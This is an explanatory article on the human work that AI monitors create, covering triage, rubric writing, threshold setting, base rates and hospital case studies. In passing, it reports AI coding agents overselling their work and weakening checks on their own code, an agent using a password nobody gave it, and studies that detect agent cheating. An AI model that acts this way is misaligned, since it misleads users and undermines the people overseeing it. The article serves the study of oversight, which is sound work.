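# The human work that AI safety and monitoring tools create

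## What is supervisory labor, and why does automation create it?

Supervisory labor is the human work of setting up, watching, correcting and answering for an automated system. Factories and aircraft have needed it for decades. Monitors are a newer source of this work. A monitor is an automated system, often an AI model, that checks the activity of AI systems, users or computer networks and flags what looks harmful or forbidden. It saves people from reading all of that activity, but they still have to judge the items it flags.

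An invented example shows the path one such item can take. A software company asks an AI agent to repair a program that has stopped producing its nightly sales report. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Over forty minutes, the agent finds a file of passwords, uses one to log in to the customer database, and counts the rows in a table. Then it fixes the program and reports success. All of this goes into the transcript, the record of the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and answers in one run.

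The monitor reads the transcript and gives it a suspicion score of 78 out of 100. The company has set the threshold at 70, and the monitor raises an alert for any transcript that scores higher. The flagged transcript joins a queue behind sixty other alerts, and a reviewer reaches it at eleven the next morning. She starts with triage, quickly sorting alerts into those to close and those to investigate. She sees that the agent used a password nobody told it to use, cannot tell from the transcript whether the agent had permission, and passes the alert to a security engineer. This hand-over is called an escalation, as is the monitor's earlier hand-over to her. The engineer suspends the agent's database access and writes to the database's owner, who replies after lunch that the sales team has always had that password and that the agent was working for them.

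The engineer closes the alert as a false alarm but leaves the suspension in place because the engineer thinks the agent should have asked. The sales team, whose report is now late again, appeals. A manager new to the case reads the transcript, restores the access, and has someone add a line about that password to the monitor's instructions. In the spring, an auditor picks the alert out of the year's records and asks who closed it, on what grounds, and why the company reversed its decision within a day, and someone has to find the answers.

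By then half a dozen people have spent time on a harmless run. Whether that is a loss depends on what the company would have done without the monitor. If it had planned to have a person read every transcript, the monitor has saved a lot of reading. If nobody would have read any of them, which seems likelier at thousands of runs a day, all of this work is new, but it gives the company a check it did not have before.

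A few quantities determine how much of this work there is. The base rate is the share of all monitored items that are harmful. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it can be very low even for an accurate monitor if the base rate is low. Review capacity is the number of alerts that the available people can judge properly in a given time. A company without enough review capacity may build a cascade, a chain of monitors in which each stage passes only the items it flags to a slower or more expensive next stage.

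### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why automation leaves people with work is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". The paper is five pages long and contains no new experiment. Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and the occasional anecdote, though later writers have relied on the paper heavily.

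Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks the operator unreliable will try to remove the operator from the system, but can automate only what he or she knows how to specify. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit people's abilities, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting whoever does them. In the invented example, the company automated the scoring but left people to settle the question of permission. Only the database's owner knew the answer, which wasn't in any transcript.

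Much of the work that remains after automation is watching the system and stepping in, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, particularly Mackworth's of 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but operators will not closely watch an alarm that has worked acceptably for a long time, so they may not notice when it fails. Making them keep a log doesn't fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An AI monitor is an alarm in this sense, so it is also unclear who would notice when it fails.

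A plant installs a computer because it makes decisions faster than the operator and takes more dimensions into account than a person can follow. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the operator's judgment wasn't good enough for the original job, it is unclear why it would be good enough for this one, and Bainbridge calls the assignment "an impossible task". The operator can accept the computer's decisions without checking them, a tendency known as automation bias, or can redo its work. Bainbridge mentions a study that Ephrath presented in 1980 in which a system performed *worse* with computer aid, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. This is only one study, but it is a direct example of an aid creating labor.

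Skills also fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has spent years only watching may now perform like the inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people more easily recall what they use often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, the software blogger Uwe Friedrichsen expects the same loss among experts who now supervise AI agents. He thinks it doesn't show yet because they began supervising only recently and still do plenty of the work themselves. He bases this prediction on Bainbridge's argument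 and offers no measurements.

Finally, automation takes away the easy parts of the job, which can make the hard parts harder. By the time an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong already, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, and is likely to have neither. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. But she also notes that where alarms are frequent, operators get a lot of practice at thinking about the process during a normal day. A busy alert queue might do the same for reviewers if they learn from the alerts, though closing hundreds of harmless password alerts mainly gives them practice at closing that kind of alert.

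### Supervisory control

Bainbridge describes the tasks left over when the designer has finished. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer and psychologist at MIT, treated this work as a job in its own right and called it supervisory control. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay written from the standpoint of 1985, Sheridan (2020) describes a person who specifies goals and constraints, typically as if-then rules, and a machine that carries out the task with its own sensors and memory and reports back. Their relationship resembles that of a boss and a subordinate. The person plans, teaches the machine the plan, monitors its execution, diagnoses failures, takes over when necessary and learns from experience.

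The idea of supervisory control grew out of remote machines, such as mechanical arms for radioactive material and vehicles for the seabed or the moon. Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that many of the tasks were too unpredictable to automate fully, while sending a person was dangerous or very expensive. Radio delay added another difficulty, because an operator on Earth who steers a distant arm sees the result of each movement late and has to move, wait and look. Supervisory control avoids these repeated waits by letting the machine act alone for a while. People who oversee AI agents are in a similar position, though their obstacle is the speed and number of the agents.

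Sheridan also observed that, for small production runs, teaching an industrial robot each new task had become a costly bottleneck, and that a human operator might still have to stand by in case something went wrong. Work had moved from doing the task to teaching the robot and waiting. In the last of Sheridan's six stages, one person supervises several processes at once. That step produces most of the saving, but it also creates a shortage of attention, because a person in charge of twenty machines that each need help only now and then will sometimes get three calls in the same minute.

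With an AI monitor, supervision has two levels. The monitor watches the agents, and people supervise the monitor by telling it what to look for, setting its threshold, judging its alerts and repairing its instructions. Sheridan's list doesn't include appeals or audits, because his supervisor directs machines but doesn't have to justify their conduct to the people it affects or to an outside examiner. Supervisory labor is a broader term that includes this justification.

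### Why the work is hard to see

The company's records of the password alert would probably show one alert, one suspension and one reversal, but they would not show the engineer working out who owned the database or the manager calming the sales team. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, the sociologist Anselm Strauss (1988) called this articulation work, which means putting tasks, sequences of tasks and whole lines of work together so that the work flows. Everyone on a project does some of it. A few people do it explicitly because coordination is their job, while others, such as the secretaries on research projects, do a great deal of it implicitly and get little credit.

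People mostly notice articulation when it breaks down. Strauss writes that when a disruption forces major changes in resources, the division of labor or who supervises whom, the process becomes "painfully explicit" to some of those involved. A monitor causes small disruptions by design, since an alert can stop one person's work, which someone else then has to restart. Strauss limited the scheme to projects, which have a goal and an end, and thought that continuing lines of work probably needed other models. The scheme therefore applies only loosely to a review queue, which never ends.

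Strauss returned to the subject with Susan Leigh Star in a 1999 article on visible and invisible work. According to a summary by Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organization research, the article examines situations where the product of the work is visible but the worker is not, where the worker is visible but the product is not, and where both are out of sight. Alert review can fit any of the three. Customers may rely on an AI service without knowing that reviewers exist. Coworkers may know the reviewers by name but be unable to point to anything the reviewers produce, because usually nothing happens when review goes well.

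The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*. The issue's introduction, quoted in *Invisible Work, a Short Essay* (2005), lists several kinds of invisible work. One is work that others consider routine but that takes considerable problem solving and knowledge, such as that of telephone operators. Triage fits this description. It looks like clicking "close" several hundred times a day, and a manager who thinks that's all it involves will hire and schedule for routine work. In *A Web on the Wind*, Nardi and Engeström (1999) say that visibility is neither good nor bad and that revealing work may have drawbacks. A company that wants to count its hidden review work, for example, will probably ask the reviewers to log it, which gives them more to do.

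### How far the plant resembles the review queue

The largest difference is time, since a plant operator may have only seconds to respond. Bainbridge argued that the fastest failures need a reliable automatic response, and that manual shutdown suits only processes that can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Much AI review can begin after the run has ended, and the transcript doesn't change while the reviewer thinks, rereads it or asks a colleague. The extra time should help, because Bainbridge found that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". But such review comes too late to prevent anything the agent did in that run.

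A company can also estimate how much its monitor misses by having people read a few hundred stored transcripts that the monitor did *not* flag. This is still labor, and if harmful runs are rare, the sample may well contain none.

Some AI review does happen live, and there the comparison with the plant fits better. In the setup Friedrichsen describes, agents write a plan and a person approves it before they act. The plans often run to more than 50 or 100 lines, sometimes several hundred, and are written in a tone of complete confidence. Most are fine. Now and then one contains a serious mistake past line 120, and the person who has approved all the earlier plans approves this one too. This is called approval fatigue: after many harmless requests, people start approving them by habit. Friedrichsen grants that office work seldom has a plant's deadlines, but points out that companies want the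 agents to work at full speed, which puts reviewers who are supposed to keep up under time pressure too.

Forty years after Bainbridge, Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, judged that the original warnings still held and added five more. One of them, that AI is "still not that intelligent", leans on the chatbots of early 2023 and has aged badly. The other four are about what people can know of a system, and they bite harder as systems improve:

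- A more intelligent and adaptive system is harder to understand, and a person's picture of it goes out of date as it changes.
- A more capable system weakens the habits, such as extra caution, by which people make up for its shortcomings.
- Its limits and biases are harder to detect, so people know less well when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it.

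Endsley's evidence comes largely from vehicles, including a count of 26 automation-related accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013, and a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed the autopilot improved their awareness of the situation while 45% reported more complacency. None of these people were reading transcripts, but the point about language seems to apply more strongly to reviewers than to drivers. A pressure gauge measures the plant independently of the controller, whereas a transcript is largely the agent's own account of its actions, written in fluent prose. If the monitor attaches a written explanation to its alert, the reviewer gets a second account of the same kind. Endsley adds that people tend to anchor on a machine's assessment and then look for evidence for or against it, so the reviewer who saw the score of 78 before opening the transcript was probably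 influenced by it. The company could hide the score until she had formed her own view, but then she would have to read every transcript without that information, and triage would take longer.

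## What work does an AI monitor create once it is running?

The password alert took up people's time after the monitor raised it, but people had also worked on the monitor before that night, since someone had to write its instructions, test them on examples and choose the threshold. A company that runs a monitor for long will probably end up with all eight of these tasks:

| Task | Who usually does it | What triggers it | What it grows with |
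|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy and rubric | Policy or safety staff, with engineers who know the agents | A new monitor or a new kind of harm | Number of forbidden behaviors, and changes to them |
| Labeling examples | Experts in the monitored work | A new or rewritten rubric | Changes |
| Setting the threshold | The monitor's engineers and the head of the review team | A launch, an overlong queue or a missed case | Changes |
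| Triage | Front-line reviewers | Every alert | Alerts |
| Investigation | Security engineers or other specialists | An escalation | Alerts, and the length of the transcripts |
| Correcting wrong decisions | Managers or appeals staff | An appeal or complaint | Alerts that led to action |
| Granting exemptions | The monitor's owner, often with security staff | Repeated alerts about the same harmless activity | Variety of users and uses |
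| Revising the monitor | Whoever wrote the rubric | A new model, tool, user group or rule | Changes |

Traffic affects most of this work through the number of alerts. At a fixed threshold, and with the same mix of activity, twice as many runs produce twice as many alerts, so triage, investigation and correction roughly double too. Writing a rubric depends much less on traffic. A company with a hundred agent runs a day needs about as good a rubric as one with a hundred thousand, so the small company puts far more work into it per run.

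The people in the second column often work in different departments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organizing oversight, uses a hiring tool as an example. A hiring manager judges whether the tool is adequate for each applicant, a technician watches its overall benchmarks, and compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. Little is known about how much time any of them spend on this work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings, and that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. The best evidence comes from a handful of case studies, which are more useful for describing the work than for measuring it.

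### Writing the rubric

A policy states what an organization forbids. A rubric is the set of instructions a monitor uses to decide whether a transcript breaks the policy. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for studying AI agents, published a detailed account of rubric work, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang looked for two behaviors in about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use. One was overselling, where the agent tells the user that the work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. The other was monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission.

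Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, wrote the first drafts of the rubrics. This saved Zhang's team some writing, but they still had to read transcripts and decide what counted as each behavior. They gave the model an informal description of each behavior, some annotated transcripts, and finished rubrics for unrelated behaviors. They reviewed the drafts and rewrote them by hand where necessary, tried them on 100 random sessions, read the cases rated severe, and rewrote the rubrics again. After several rounds of this, they had a second model argue against every severe verdict, then read the disagreements and made further changes.

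The finished rubrics run to several thousand words for just two behaviors, and much of that covers borderline cases. For example, an agent might skip the automatic checks that normally run before it saves a change to the code. This counts as evasion if the user only said to get the job done, but not if the user told the agent to skip the checks. The case is less clear when a file of project instructions tells every agent to skip them, and the team decided to accept a clear written instruction as permission. Someone has to think of each such case, or find it in a transcript, and then decide how to classify it.

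The team found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behavior therefore describes only the public sessions. The rate across all 8,600 sessions is nearer 1%. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break.

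These rates make rubric work slow. At 2%, a random hundred sessions contain about two severe cases of each behavior, and at Transluce's own rates they would probably contain none. Whoever tunes the rubric has to read many transcripts to get a few useful examples, or find them some other way. This effort also limits what people try to monitor. Zhang's team chose not to measure laziness, partly because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something.

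### Labeling examples

To test whether a monitor follows its rubric, people read a set of transcripts, record the right verdict for each, and compare the monitor's verdicts with theirs. They may have to repeat this work because their criteria can change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied developers who used one AI model to grade the outputs of another, and found that the developers kept changing their criteria as they graded, a pattern it calls criteria drift.

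Because grading criteria drift, labels from last week may be wrong under this week's rubric, so people have to reassess transcripts they have already read. The participants also graded inconsistently. The study mentions majority voting as one remedy, but using three graders triples the hours. These findings still apply even though the 2024 models are out of date, because they are about the graders, who have to decide what they want to forbid however good the model is.

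It is also unclear when to stop tuning. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for teams that use AI models as judges, includes questions about how the team chose its criteria, whether the test set had hard cases, and what criterion the team used to stop tuning. Many teams probably stop because they run out of time.

### Setting the threshold

Choosing a threshold takes little time compared with writing a rubric, but it largely determines how many hours triage and investigation will take, because a lower threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Duke University Hospital had to make this choice for Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates every hour how likely each emergency department patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports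 that the team chose the threshold based on precision and the number of alerts. They agreed that up to four high-risk alerts an hour was the ideal volume for one nurse. The system ran silently for three months before launch, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, 72 hours after the fact, to check that the threshold made sense.

The Duke team therefore considered review capacity when it first set the threshold. A company that sets the threshold before finding reviewers will learn how much they can review only when a backlog forms.

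### Triage and investigation

Triage usually takes minutes per alert. Investigation takes longer because it often requires information outside the transcript, such as what the database owner knew about the password. Similarly, Zhang's team couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered because they didn't have the full codebase.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe what this kind of work involves. One of their field sites was a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh talked with the team, sat in on its meetings, and recorded how its members decided whether an agent had done a task properly. They didn't time the work, so their cases show what kinds of effort it takes but not how much.

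Their clearest case is an audit of a finished run. The team had asked an agent to compare the speeds of fruit flies with a small light on and off. The proper method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted error, so anyone who checked only the output would have accepted them. When the lead researcher went through the steps, he found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. He called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Only someone who knew the laboratory's method could have caught the mistake, so a general pool of reviewers probably would have missed it.

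Agents' message logs can also be too long to check quickly. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to name the two US cities farthest apart among the birthplaces of presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them all to audit the answer would take half an hour at an ordinary reading speed.

Watching live adds time pressure, so people need quick signs that something has gone wrong. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something is wrong. But the plot can still look fine when every label is off by one video frame. This can happen because the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, and an agent may not adjust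 for this when it moves data between them. Someone with Ryo's knowledge has to invent a check like this for each kind of task and know which errors it misses. The laboratory didn't watch its agents continuously, so this case is weaker evidence about live monitoring than about the preparation it needs.

Steering, which means instructing and restricting the agent before it starts, moves the work earlier. The laboratory's members debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to fill in the method, which it could get wrong, while a full one required the scientists to spell out intermediate steps and file conventions in advance. One of them worried that this would "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run. Giving the solution away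 isn't a problem outside a test, but a user who has to write out every step has already done a good part of the job.

### Corrections, exemptions and revisions

If a false alarm only puts an item in a queue, someone has to read the item. If it also suspends an account or blocks an agent, someone has to reverse the action, tell the people affected, and find out whether the same mistake affected anyone else. The amount of correction work depends heavily on which actions the company lets the monitor take without human approval, and also on whether people complain. A team that works around a mistaken block without reporting it creates no correction work, but it still loses time.

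Companies add exemptions when the same alert keeps recurring. The line about the sales team's password was an exemption, and it will save reviewers time every night. But it could also let an agent use that password for something else without being flagged, so a careful company limits the exemption to one team and one purpose, gives it an expiry date, and has someone review it then. With enough exemptions, maintaining them becomes a regular job.

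Revision is the task most likely to surprise a company. Criteria depend partly on the outputs that people have seen, so *Who Validates the Validators?* warns that any change to the system, such as replacing one model with another, can set off criteria drift again. A new model may write differently, use other tools or misbehave in ways the rubric doesn't mention. A monitor can also get worse when nobody has changed it. In *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, KFF Health News reported on an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, to remind doctors to discuss those patients' wishes with them. During the covid-19 pandemic, the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, and staff found out through a routine check, which someone had to schedule.

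Revising a monitor gets harder once people act on its alerts. Sendak points out that Sepsis Watch may prompt treatment for patients who then never develop sepsis, which makes the data less reliable for retraining the model. Similarly, a company that blocks a suspicious agent early may never learn what the agent would have done.

### The nurses at Duke

On paper, the daily work of Sepsis Watch was modest. About 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 more were at high risk, far below the limit of four high-risk alerts an hour. A rapid response nurse, who normally helped with deteriorating patients around the hospital, watched the list on a tablet, checked the patient's chart, and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge in the emergency department. If the physician agreed, the nurse made sure the staff completed the treatment steps.

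The hospital had planned those calls, but much less of the work needed to make them succeed. *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's 2020 Data & Society report on Sepsis Watch, calls this "repair work" because a new system breaks existing relationships and routines, and people have to mend them before the system is useful. Nurses did most of this work. They now had to phone senior physicians they had often never met about patients they hadn't seen, which reversed the usual chain of command. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes one nurse's reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" Head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over.

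*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians, held a few months after the launch. The nurses had worked out their own methods, such as grouping several patients into one call, avoiding calling near the end of a shift, and mentioning details from the chart to show that they had read it. They sometimes waited for more test results before phoning, which used up some of the early warning the system was supposed to give. When physicians asked why a patient's score was high, the nurses couldn't say, because the system gives no reasons. Some physicians worried that they could be sued if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

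The calls also burdened physicians. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow" and even less helpful when it contained nothing new. Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures for a patient reliably led to a call an hour later. The physician already suspected an infection, and the alert was apparently based on signs of that suspicion. Such an alert may be correct and still waste everyone's time. The team later dropped the requirement to call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, an exemption of the kind described above.

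Several of the nurses enjoyed the detective work and took pride in the new role, and one preferred it to the physical work of the ward. Physicians said they paid attention when a person phoned but tended to ignore automatic pop-ups. These accounts may be too favorable, because four of the fifteen people Sandhu interviewed had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and several of the model's named inventors helped write the study. Elish and Watkins, who studied the project from outside the hospital, stress that repair work is often hidden and undervalued.

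According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, hospital managers reported dramatically better care, and Elish and Watkins wondered whether this was because the nurses' calls kept sepsis on the physicians' minds. If so, a hospital that installed the software but cut the calls to save labor would lose most of the benefit.

### Why budgets miss this work

Sendak reports that Duke staff spent about 8,000 hours developing the system and bringing it into use, an estimate made for internal accounting that leaves out the many students and trainees who helped. At about 21 flagged patients a day, that is roughly an hour of preparation for every alert in the first year. The estimate doesn't cover the time that nurses spend on calls and physicians lose to interruptions once the system is running. That time comes from staff who were already employed to do other work.

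Companies that buy monitors face the same problem. The team that buys the tool can show that it has less to read, but the new work falls to other people. The alerts go to the security team, the appeals go to managers, and the question about the password goes to a database owner who has never heard of the monitor. None of them has a budget for this work, and each loses only an hour now and then. The work also begins after the company has approved and bought the tool. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, described hospitals facing the cost of this work in their 2025 budgets, and quoted Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, on the risk that AI makes care more expensive. Organizations would at least see the cost if they followed Passi and Singh's recommendation to give oversight dedicated time, training and staff instead of adding it informally to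 a full workload.

### A simple account of net hours

A company can put the whole thing into one line:

Net hours saved = hours removed − (tuning + review + correction + documentation)

A running AI monitor creates work in tuning, review, correction and documentation. Tuning covers setting and revising the rubric, labels and threshold. Review covers triaging and investigating what the monitor flags. Correction includes granting exemptions, and documentation means keeping the records that auditors will later ask for.

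The following numbers are invented. A company has 10,000 agent runs a week, and its staff used to spend 50 hours a week reading 200 of the transcripts, at 15 minutes each. A monitor replaces that reading and raises 120 alerts a week. Triage takes 5 minutes per alert (10 hours), and 20 of the alerts need a 45-minute investigation (15 hours). Four wrong decisions take 2 hours each to fix (8 hours), notes take 3 minutes per alert (6 hours), and routine tuning takes 6 hours. The second column shows a company that never read any transcripts. The third shows the first company with twice the traffic, assuming it would still have read 200 transcripts a week without the monitor.

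| Illustrative hours per week | Used to read 200 transcripts | Used to read none | Traffic doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours removed | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tuning | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Review | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Correction | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Documentation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Net hours saved** | **5** | **−45** | **−34** |

In the first column, the company as a whole saves 5 hours a week. If the team that bought the monitor used to do the reading and now does only the tuning, it saves 44 hours. The security team loses 31 hours to review and documentation, and everyone else loses 8.

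A monitor with a negative result can still be worth buying, since one prevented disaster could justify years of lost hours. The account measures only labor, and it counts all hours equally, although an hour of a database specialist's time may be much harder to find than an hour of triage.

It also describes a week in which nothing changes. Suppose the company switches its agents to a new model, and has to relabel 150 transcripts at 10 minutes each (25 hours) and spend 20 hours rewriting and testing the rubric. Those 45 hours would cancel nine weeks of the saving in the first column, so a company that changed models every two months would save no time.

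## Why do accurate monitors still raise mostly false alarms?

The net-hours example assumed 120 alerts a week. The real number depends on how many sessions the monitor reads (a session is one run of an agent), how many of them are harmful, and how often the monitor misjudges each kind. A monitor that judges 95% of sessions correctly can still raise mostly false alarms. Harmless sessions usually outnumber harmful ones by so much that wrongly flagging a few in every hundred produces more alerts than flagging every harmful one.

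### How to calculate precision

Call the number of sessions N, the base rate b, the true-positive rate t and the false-positive rate f. There are N × b harmful sessions, and the monitor flags a share t of them, which gives N × b × t true alerts. The other N × (1 − b) sessions are harmless, and the monitor flags a share f of those, which gives N × (1 − b) × f false alerts. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels out:

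Precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Precision therefore doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. Dividing the false alerts by the true ones gives a version that is easier to work out in one's head:

False alerts per true alert = ((1 − b) / b) × (f / t)

The first factor is the number of harmless sessions for every harmful one, which a better monitor does not change. If there are 999 harmless sessions for each harmful one, the monitor has to be 999 times as likely to flag a harmful session as a harmless one for even half of its alerts to be right.

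A hypothetical company's agents run a million sessions a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. The table compares two thresholds for the same monitor.

| Invented example, per day | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5% | 0.1% |
| True alerts | 900 | 600 |
| False alerts | 49,950 | 999 |
| All alerts | 50,850 | 1,599 |
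| Precision | 1.8% | 37.5% |
| Review hours, at 5 minutes per alert | about 4,240 | about 133 |
| Reviewers, at 6 hours a day | about 700 | about 22 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 100 | 400 |

At the lower threshold, the company needs about 700 reviewers, who spend 98% of their time on harmless sessions. The stricter threshold reduces that to 22 reviewers but misses four times as many harmful sessions. The five minutes covers only triage, so any investigation takes additional time.

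Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the two thresholds. The monitor classifies 95.0% of sessions correctly at the lower threshold and 99.9% at the stricter one, but a monitor that never flagged anything would also be right about 99.9% of sessions.

### The base-rate fallacy in security

Psychologists use the term "base-rate fallacy" for the habit of ignoring the base rate. Axelsson applied this idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), starting with a medical example. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

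Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms would fall only slightly, to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, that share would fall to about 2%, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms. In the published tests he examined, a few real detectors came close to the required false-positive rate, but several had rates ten to a thousand times too high.

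Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were guesses, and agents may misbehave more often than intruders break in. Zhang's rate of about 2% for severe misbehavior in public coding sessions is a thousand times Axelsson's base rate, but it is measured per session, while Axelsson's is per log record. Axelsson listed the choice of unit as an open problem, and it matters for AI monitors too. If a monitor scores each action separately, wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless actions, and makes independent mistakes, a harmless session with 200 actions has an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Buyers should therefore ask whether a monitor's false-positive rate is per action or per session.

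### Choosing a threshold

Plotting a monitor's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the opposite corner where it flags everything, and a monitor that guessed at random would lie on the straight line between them. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. But the AUROC covers the whole curve, while a company with a low base rate can use only the far left end, where the monitor flags very few harmless sessions.

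The right threshold depends on how much damage missed sessions do and how much review time false alarms take. In the invented example, lowering the threshold adds 49,251 alerts and catches 300 more harmful sessions. That is about 164 alerts, or nearly 14 hours of review, for each additional harmful session caught. If an hour of review costs $60, the lower threshold is worth using only if catching a harmful session prevents more than about $820 of damage on average. An agent that overstates how well it tested a program probably does less damage than that, while one that deletes a customer database does far more. This is a reason to set a separate threshold for each behavior.

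More generally, it makes sense to keep lowering the threshold as long as the precision of the added alerts, multiplied by the damage that a catch prevents, exceeds the cost of reviewing one alert. Using the precision of all alerts together would overstate the benefit, because 1.8% of all alerts at the lower threshold are real but only 0.6% of the added ones are.

Few companies know these costs, so they often set the threshold by how many alerts their reviewers can read, as happened with the nurses at Duke. Suppose the invented company has 50 reviewers. Alerts above the stricter threshold keep 22 of them busy, and the other 28 can read about 2,000 more alerts a day. If they pick these at random from the 49,251 between the two thresholds, they will catch about 12 more harmful sessions. An intermediate threshold would probably catch more for the same effort. But the random sample also shows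 the company what kinds of sessions score just below the stricter threshold, which it would not otherwise know.

### Why the choice needs fresh human labels

To locate a threshold on the curve, the company needs the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates on its own traffic, and someone has to supply correct verdicts to compare with the monitor's. The false-positive rate is fairly easy to estimate because reviewers already judge the alerts. The company can count the false alerts and divide by the number of harmless sessions, which is close to the total number of sessions when the base rate is low.

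The true-positive rate is much harder to measure because a missed session raises no alert. At the stricter threshold, the 400 missed sessions are among 998,401 unflagged ones, or about 1 in 2,500. Finding 30 of them by random reading would take about 75,000 transcripts and 6,240 hours, which is 47 days of work for all 22 reviewers. Reading more of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold takes less time, but it misses any harmful session that the monitor scored at zero. The company can also plant known harmful transcripts and count how many the monitor flags, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

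### When an old threshold stops fitting

A threshold of 70 applies only to a specific monitor, the agents it reads, and the users those agents work for. Changing any of the three can make the threshold wrong.

Changing the monitor can greatly change the number of false alarms. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models the same instructions and about 5,000 examples of cheating and honest work, and used a threshold of 50 out of 100 for all of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the honest examples and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%, mainly because GPT-5 Nano gave higher scores to everything. In the million-session example, a company that switched from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to GPT-5 Nano and kept its threshold would go from about 22,000 false alerts a day to about 353,000, even if its agents behaved the same.

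The threshold can also become wrong when agents do new kinds of work. The four strongest models that completed the whole test caught a smaller share of the cheating, by 25 to 28 percentage points, in transcripts of agents using tools over many steps than in the other examples. Quan and colleagues caution that the tasks, lengths and types of cheating also differed, so the tools may not be the cause.

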